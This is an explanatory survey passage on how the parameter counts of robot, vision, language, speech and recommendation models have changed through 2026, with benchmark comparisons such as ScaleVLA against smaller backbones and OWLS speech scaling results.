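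The parameter count of the largest model that directly controlled a robot grew about 46,000-fold in five years, from the grasping network of 2018 to RT-2. This is 0.9 orders of magnitude per year, the same rate that Villalobos's team found for all notable models from 2018 to 2022. Almost none of the growth came from robotics, because RT-2 took its parameters from models that other teams had built for images and text, and it learned from much the same demonstrations as RT-1. The image and text models gave RT-2 no new physical skills, and it still couldn't fold a towel or wipe a surface with one.

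The 55-billion-parameter version was too large for the computers that robots normally use, so the team ran it on several processors in a data center and sent the movements to the robot over a network. Even then, it produced only one to three movements per second.

### Smaller vision and robot models

Very large models can be used to train small ones. In distillation, a small model (the student) learns to reproduce the predictions of a large one (the teacher). Dehghani and colleagues used ViT-22B to train a student of about 300 million parameters that scored 89.6% on ImageNet. The best earlier model of that size in their comparison scored 88.5%. The student also matched the frozen ViT-22B, though it had the advantage of having all its parameters trained for the task.

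Better proportions helped too. In *Getting ViT in Shape* (2023), Alabdulmohsin, Zhai and colleagues fitted scaling laws to find the best shape for a vision transformer given a fixed amount of training computation. They concluded that as the budget grows, the hidden layers inside each block should widen fastest, and depth should grow faster than overall width. ViT-22B had grown almost entirely in width. Their model, SoViT-400M, has about 428 million parameters, less than a quarter as many as ViT-G. It reached 90.3% on ImageNet, close to ViT-G's 90.45%, with less than half the computation per image.

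Some developers still built very large models. In February 2024, Sun, Wang and colleagues introduced *EVA-CLIP-18B*, an openly released model with 18 billion parameters that matches images to captions. It averaged 80.7% on 27 image-classification tests without training on any of them, and it beat its 5-billion-parameter predecessor although its training dataset was no larger. Vision models were still improving with size, but for many uses much smaller models were now nearly as accurate.

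In robotics, a smaller model outperformed the largest one. *OpenVLA* (2024) introduced a publicly available vision-language-action model with a 7-billion-parameter language backbone and image encoders of about 600 million parameters. The model is usually labeled as 7 billion, but *VLM4VLA* (2026) puts the total at about 7.7 billion. Across 29 tasks on two types of robot, OpenVLA's success rate was 16.5 percentage points higher than that of RT-2-X, a 55-billion-parameter version of RT-2 trained on data from many kinds of robots.

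The models also differed in data and design, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. OpenVLA learned from 970,000 demonstrations, and its developers attributed its performance to the variety of that data and to its new components. One of their smaller experiments suggests that design mattered, since changing only the pretrained backbone raised success rates by about 10 percentage points. They attributed the gain to the new backbone being better at judging where things are in an image. RT-2-X still outperformed OpenVLA on tasks that depended on knowledge from the web, the area where RT-2's largest version had done best.

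*OpenVLA* reports that its model takes up 15 gigabytes and chooses about six movements per second on a single consumer graphics card. The smaller size meant that a laboratory could run the model next to the robot and retrain it for new tasks. Most open robot models since then have also had backbones of roughly 1 to 10 billion parameters.

### Language models probably shrank too

By the end of 2024 the leading language models also seemed to be getting smaller. In the Epoch AI newsletter *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, Erdil (2024) put GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion parameters, OpenAI's later GPT-4o at around 200 billion and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at around 400 billion. None of these figures comes from the companies, which kept the sizes secret.

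Erdil estimated the models' sizes from their speed and price. OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens per second and charged $10 per million tokens of output. The original GPT-4 cost $60, and GPT-4 Turbo, an intermediate model, cost $30 and ran at no more than about 55 tokens per second. From a model of the cost of running GPT-4 on rented processors, Erdil calculated that GPT-4o had to be about an eighth the size of GPT-4 to be that fast and cheap. The estimate for GPT-4o could easily be off by a factor of two, and the one for Claude was closer to a guess. Prices include an unknown profit margin, and the speed of a mixture of experts depends heavily on its active parameters.

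Openly released models gave firmer evidence that a model no longer needed GPT-4's parameter count to match its results, whatever the exact size of GPT-4o. Meta's Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, and Mistral Large 2, with 123 billion, both outperformed the original GPT-4 on a combined index of benchmarks.

Erdil offered several reasons for the change:

- **Running costs.** Demand surged after ChatGPT and GPT-4, so companies spent much more on running models. A smaller model trained on extra data costs more to train for a given quality but less to run.
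- **Distillation.** Companies could train small models on the output of large ones. Erdil thought that both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had probably come about this way.
- **Revised scaling laws.** Hoffmann's team had shown that developers should use smaller models and more data than the 2020 scaling law recommended.
- **Longer reasoning.** When a model writes many tokens of reasoning before each answer, the speed and cost of every token matter more.
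- **Synthetic data.** Companies could spend computation on generating better training text instead of on a larger model.

The concern with running costs resembles one in robotics, where a slow model slows down the robot. Erdil didn't expect models to keep shrinking, because the switch to Hoffmann's scaling law could happen only once, demand was unlikely to jump so sharply again, and better hardware would make larger models affordable. Erdil gave about an 80% chance that most of the next generation would have more parameters than GPT-4.

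## 2025 and 2026: how large the models are now

The largest openly released language model in late 2026 is Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It is a mixture of experts with 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active for each token (*Kimi K3*, 2026). Before its release in July, the largest Chinese models had 1.6 trillion parameters (AAP, *Chinese startup unveils world's largest open AI model*).

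Kimi K3 has five times as many parameters as PaLM had in 2022, which is growth of about 0.17 orders of magnitude per year. But it uses only a fifth as many parameters per token as PaLM, which was dense and used all 540 billion. Google's Switch Transformer, a mixture of experts, had already reached 1.6 trillion parameters in 2021, and the maximum hasn't doubled since.

Models larger than Kimi K3 probably exist. 新智元's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that Elon Musk announced a 6-trillion-parameter Grok 5 in November 2025, twice the size of Grok 3 and Grok 4. By this account Grok 4 is already slightly larger than Kimi K3, though the figure rests on Musk's word. In April 2026 Musk said models of 6 and 10 trillion parameters were in training, but Grok 5 was still unreleased in early December. Moonshot's Kimi K3 announcement ranks the model behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6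 Sol, but the sizes of those two are secret, and their better results don't show that they are larger.

Language models have also begun to use large embedding tables like those in recommendation models. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* lists a 1.6-trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Meituan that keeps about 135 billion of its parameters in lookup tables for short sequences of tokens. Other new models use some parameters more than once. Inkling 2 Mini runs its middle layers three times, so its 3.4 billion distinct active parameters require as much computation as 5.4 billion used once.

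### Vision

Vision encoders have not matched this growth. No one appears to have published one larger than ViT-22B since 2023. The largest recent encoder, Meta's DINOv3, has about 7 billion parameters, a third as many as ViT-22B.

DINOv3 is also used to train smaller models. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that a distilled student with 840 million parameters, about an eighth as many as the full model, performs nearly as well. This makes the large model worth training even if few people run it. The video encoders in *V-JEPA 2* (2025) are also smaller than the full DINOv3, with 300 million to 1 billion parameters. During training, a separate 22-million-parameter network predicts hidden parts of the video.

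Many people now use vision encoders as a small part of models that answer questions about images. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL uses encoders of 0.3 to 0.4 billion parameters, although its largest version has 235 billion in total. InternVL3.5, from Shanghai AI Laboratory, uses an encoder of either 0.3 or 6 billion parameters, and the larger one is about 2.5% of the biggest InternVL3.5 model. The encoder only has to turn the image into useful tokens, and the language backbone does most of the reasoning about them.

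A larger vision encoder doesn't always improve a multimodal language model. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) attached many encoders to the same small language models and averaged their scores on 11 tests. With one of these language models, the smallest version of DINOv2, DINOv3's predecessor, averaged 36.3, while a version about four times as large averaged 34.0. Both ranked far down the list, so the result is weak evidence about the best encoders, but it shows that size can matter less than how well an encoder's output suits the language model.

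Kimi K3 can also process images, so it could be counted as a vision model with 2.8 trillion parameters, but nearly all of them belong to the language backbone. Image generators fall between the two extremes in size. Tencent's HunyuanImage 3.0, from 2025, is a mixture of experts with 80 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active.

### Speech

The largest speech recognition model with a published size has 18 billion parameters (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2025, *OWLS*). The largest dense speech recognizers of 2021 had 10 billion, so the maximum size grew by less than 0.1 orders of magnitude per year.

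Chen's team trained models of seven sizes, from 0.25 to 18 billion parameters, on the same 180,000 hours of public recordings in 150 languages. All the models used the same training settings, which makes the effect of size easier to isolate than in most comparisons. Some models may have performed worse as a result, because the best settings can change with size.

On six English test sets, the average word error rate fell from 12.1% with 0.25 billion parameters to 6.3% with 9 billion. Going from 2 to 9 billion removed only 11% of the remaining errors, which implies that the 2-billion-parameter model had an error rate of about 7.1%. Larger models helped more with languages that had little training data. For the 50 languages with the least data, the average error rate fell from 59% with 1 billion parameters to 45% with 9 billion.

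Doubling the size again, to 18 billion parameters, added little. The larger model tied with the 9-billion one on a Mandarin test, did slightly worse on English audiobooks and Japanese, and did better on Korean, with an error rate of 15.2% against 15.8%. Training it on twice as much data lowered the Korean error rate to 15.0%. The latest large version of Whisper, with less than a tenth of the parameters, had an error rate of 13.4% on the same Korean test, though it made twice as many errors in Japanese.

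Larger models cost more to run, but a small model can spend the same computation on a wider search. In beam search, a recognizer keeps several candidate transcripts as it goes along and picks the best one at the end. Chen and colleagues gave the smaller models more candidates so that each model used a roughly similar amount of computation on a set of difficult English audiobooks:

| Parameters | Candidates kept | Computation (trillion FLOP) | Word error rate |
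|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 billion | 10 | 48.7 | 8.33% |
| 2 billion | 4 | 36.2 | 4.69% |
| 4 billion | 2 | 42.3 | 4.52% |
| 9 billion | 1 | 47.7 | 4.52% |

The wider search didn't make up for the smallest model's size, but the 4-billion-parameter model matched the 9-billion one with slightly less computation. For English audiobooks, there was little reason to use more than 2 to 4 billion parameters.

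The larger models did better partly because they had learned spelling. In Japanese and Chinese, the same sounds can be written with different characters, and the large models were much better at choosing the right ones. When Chen's team converted all the transcripts to a single way of writing, so that only the sounds counted, the small models did nearly as well as the large ones.

The models also translated speech, and translation improved greatly with size in most language pairs. From English to German, the score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, rose from 16.6 at 1 billion parameters to 28.9 at 9 billion. But size couldn't make up for missing data. From Japanese to English, the score barely rose at any size, because the training data contained only one hour of such translations. A 1-billion-parameter model also soon stopped improving in many languages as its training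 data grew to 180,000 hours, but it improved again in several of them when the team added recordings from a new source.

Meta's Omnilingual ASR, a speech recognition model from late 2025, has versions with 300 million to 7 billion parameters. It recognizes more than 1,600 languages, and the largest version has a character error rate below 10% in 78% of them.

Some large language models now take in speech directly. Raschka lists an "omnimodal" model, which handles sound and images as well as text, with 1.02 trillion parameters, of which 42 billion are active. As in models that take in images, most of the parameters are in the language backbone, so the total does not mean that speech recognizers have grown a hundredfold.

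### Robots

Most robot policies still use small backbones. The backbone of GR00T N1.7, NVIDIA's model for humanoid robots, has 2 billion parameters, fewer than OpenVLA's. *ScaleVLA* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) tested one with 552 billion, ten times the size of RT-2 and almost exactly the size of PaLM-E. PaLM-E is a planner, whereas ScaleVLA's backbone feeds directly into the choice of movements.

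The backbone is DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a mixture of experts trained on images and text. Yu's team froze it and trained only an action head, a smaller network that produces the movements. The system works in four steps:

1. A vision encoder turns the camera images into tokens, and the first 20 of the backbone's 40 layers process them together with the written instruction. The other 20 layers never run, because the robot needs no text output.
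2. The action head reads the result, along with the current position of the robot's joints and grippers.
3. It starts from random numbers and adjusts them in four steps until they form a short series of movements.
4. The robot carries out some or all of the series before the backbone runs again.

The action head learns the third step by flow matching. During training, the team mixes a demonstrated series of movements A with random noise ε:

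A_τ = (1 − τ)ε + τA

At τ = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at τ = 1 it is the demonstration. The head learns to predict A − ε, the direction from the noise to the demonstration.

Yu's team trained the same action head on six backbones and compared them on simulated tasks. LIBERO is a set of tabletop tasks, LIBERO-PRO changes the objects or surroundings without retraining, and RoboCasa uses unfamiliar kitchens:

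| Backbone | Parameters | LIBERO | LIBERO-PRO | RoboCasa | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 2 billion | 91.2% | 29.3% | 45.2% | 117 ms |
| Cosmos-Reason2 | 2 billion | 90.7% | 23.3% | 42.8% | 115 ms |
| Cosmos-Reason2 | 8 billion | 93.7% | 31.3% | 45.6% | 125 ms |
| Qwen3-VL | 32 billion | 93.6% | 22.8% | 43.3% | 143 ms |
| Cosmos-Reason2 | 32 billion | 94.0% | 30.1% | – | 141 ms |
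| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 552 billion | 96.1% | 45.1% | 54.9% | 216 ms |

(The RoboCasa column is for policies trained on 100 demonstrations per task.)

The 552-billion-parameter backbone scored highest on every benchmark, with its widest lead on LIBERO-PRO. Size is probably not the main reason, because results on RoboCasa were flat between 2 and 32 billion parameters, and on LIBERO-PRO the 32-billion version of Qwen3-VL did worse than the 2-billion version.

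The largest backbone, DeepSeek's, differs from the other five in more than size. The five smaller backbones all belong to one family, since NVIDIA built Cosmos-Reason2 on Qwen3-VL. DeepSeek's had different training data and received more detailed input in the RoboCasa timing test, with 568 tokens per decision against 212. More tokens could help a robot judge exactly where things are, whatever the size of the backbone.

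The system also uses far fewer than 552 billion parameters at a time. Raschka lists a model with the same size and layout, presumably this one, that has 8 billion active parameters when reading, which is all ScaleVLA does, and 16 billion when writing. The smaller backbones also stop partway through their layers. The 32-billion-parameter ones run 37 of their 64 layers, or roughly 18 billion parameters. The largest backbone therefore does less arithmetic per token than the 32-billion-parameter ones.

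This helps explain why a backbone 276 times as large as the smallest takes less than twice as long per decision. The action head also adds about 70 milliseconds with any of the backbones. However, ScaleVLA reached its speed using four data-center processors, while each of the others used one.

The results for learning from few demonstrations are more persuasive, though they depend partly on training time. With five demonstrations per task and 5,000 training steps, ScaleVLA succeeded on 77.4% of attempts in one LIBERO set, compared with 39.4% for the 2-billion-parameter Cosmos-Reason2. After 20,000 steps, the smaller model reached 67.4%, while ScaleVLA stayed at about 77%. On longer tasks, extra training also narrowed the gap, from 38 points to 21. With 50 demonstrations, the 32-billion-parameter backbone matched ScaleVLA on the first set, and the 8-billion-parameter one matched it on the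 longer tasks.

Yu and colleagues also tried three policies on a real two-armed robot, which had to pick up a phone charger, pass it from one hand to the other and plug it in. ScaleVLA succeeded in 9 of 10 attempts and the 2-billion-parameter policy in 4 of 10. With so few attempts, two equally good policies would differ by at least that much about 6% of the time. A third policy, which succeeded in 8 of 10, used the backbone of π0.5, a much smaller model that its developers had already trained on large amounts of robot data. When the team moved the charger or the socket to unfamiliar positions, ScaleVLA succeeded in 8 of 15 attempts, the 2-billion-parameter policy in 5 and the π0.5-based policy in 7. Training a small backbone on robot data may therefore provide much of the benefit of using a huge one. Each policy also came from a single training run, so some of the differences could be luck.

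Companies may not need a dedicated robot-control model. Yu's team cites studies in which GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model of unknown size, controlled robots directly. But it is slow and expensive because it reasons at length before each action.

### Recommendation

In 2021, Meta's largest recommendation model had 12 trillion parameters, far more than today's largest language models. Since then, developers of recommendation models have concentrated on the small part of the model that does the computation.

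Meta's HSTU, introduced in *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2024), was an early example. It treats a person's past actions as a sequence, much as a language model treats words, and predicts what the person will do next. The largest version had 1.5 trillion parameters, an eighth as many as the 2021 model, and improved results by 12.4% in tests on real users. In the paper's experiments, the older DLRM design stopped improving at about 200 billion parameters, while HSTU kept improving with more training computation. This agrees with the earlier finding that extra parameters had nearly stopped helping DLRM.

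*RankMixer* (2025) describes a ranking model from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, with about a billion non-embedding parameters. That is close to 100 times as many as its predecessor had, yet the model responds about as quickly. Older recommendation models left most of a graphics processor's capacity idle because they consisted of many small operations that it couldn't run efficiently. RankMixer replaced these with large matrix multiplications, which raised the processor's speed from 4.5% to 45% of its maximum. The model could therefore do much of the extra arithmetic without taking longer. Meta's Kunlun design later raised this percentage from 17% to 37% on newer processors.

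Counting only non-embedding parameters, recommendation models are now about as large as many vision encoders and speech recognizers. A billion such parameters is roughly 400 times as many as Meta's 12-trillion-parameter model has outside its embedding tables.

Meta also emphasized computation in its later descriptions of its advertising models. In 2025 it reported that it had trained GEM, its largest, with 23 times as much effective computation as before, by using 16 times as many processors and using each one more efficiently.

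Developers now have less reason to make the embedding tables bigger. Wider tables brought no gain in UniDot, another new design, and Tencent has worked on compressing its tables.
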